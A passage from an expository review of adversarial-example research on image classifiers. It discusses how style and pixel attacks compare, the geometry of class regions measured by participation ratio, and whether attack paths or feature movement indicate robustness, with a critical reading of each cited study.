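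Defences designed for pixel attacks often failed against style attacks. The detector of Roth and colleagues, which adds noise and monitors the features before the logits, detected 99.6% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.04% of style attacks. Adversarial training with PGD cut PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 44.2%, but reduced the style attack's only from 100% to 94.0%. Training on style attacks lowered their success rate to 73.3%, but PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

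### How large is the set of inputs with one label?

Models of the residual usually start from a particular image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%. These inputs have no clean counterpart, because the noise belongs to no class.

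To estimate how many dimensions the set fills, they used the participation ratio of the samples:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally along all directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. An ordinary ImageNet network filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when a meaningless string of letters replaced the class name.

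Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it. In their simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, the average squared distance from a random image to it is about (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, this is 470 when d = 250 and 2 when d = 3,060.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and their sets were further from random images. Even the most robust network had a ratio of about 250. Samples looked like recognisable animals only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with low ratios.

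The correlation is real, but it does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Strictly, every such set has full dimension, because a point well inside it can move slightly in any direction and still have a probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on how they were made. If a tiny change is enough to give noise a confident label, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise, so the ratio must be high. A short distance to the set can therefore cause a high ratio, as well as result from one. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

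The theory of Salvatore and colleagues fits better as a supplement to explanations based on linearity or non-robust features, although they present it as an alternative. A linear classifier with two classes also gives each label to a region of full dimension, which is everything on one side of a boundary. The participation ratio describes where errors lie in the input space, while the residual describes how a particular perturbation changes the features on the way to an error.

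### Does geometry measure robustness?

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed PGD step by step on three small networks trained on Fashion MNIST, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at pixel limits of 0.1 and 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but when the attack's limit was 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the path of an attack does not reliably show how robust a network is.

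The comparison of loss curves is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where similar curves are expected because the networks had similar accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%).

Early in the attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in the network trained with a limit of 0.1 and 0.20 in the other network. We would expect a nearly linear network to have a steady gradient, but the network with the steadier gradient was the one that failed under the larger attack. This doesn't contradict the residual models, because Durgule measured losses and pixel gradients, not hidden features. It does suggest that good behaviour within one limit may not continue beyond it.

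Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured hidden features in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They reduced the last hidden layer to three dimensions, then divided the average distance between clean and attacked images by the typical distance between two clean images. Networks trained on one kind of attack lost the least accuracy under that same attack, but their features moved the most when averaged over all three kinds of attack.

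The results seem to conflict mainly because the attacks differ in strength. All three attacks take a single gradient step. In the "ℓ∞ step", only the pixel with the steepest slope changes by the full limit, while the gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by that much. The table shows accuracy losses, in percentage points, at the second-largest of five attack sizes.

| Training | Length of the training attack's δ | Loss under the training attack | Loss under the gradient sign method |
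|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign method | 1.33 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| ℓ2 step | 0.76 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| ℓ∞ step | 0.32 | 8.9 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary | – | – | 59.7 |

The networks trained with the ℓ∞ step looked best because they were given the weakest test. Under the gradient sign method, the three groups of adversarially trained networks ranked in the same order by accuracy as by average feature movement. Ismalej and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how hard the tests were.

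Feature movement and accuracy loss were still not proportional. Under the largest gradient-sign attack, training with the ℓ∞ step reduced feature movement by 28% relative to ordinary training, but reduced accuracy loss by only 16%. Training with the gradient sign method reduced feature movement by 50% and accuracy loss by 62%. The residual models allow for this because the measure captures how far the features moved, but not whether they moved along the readout direction.
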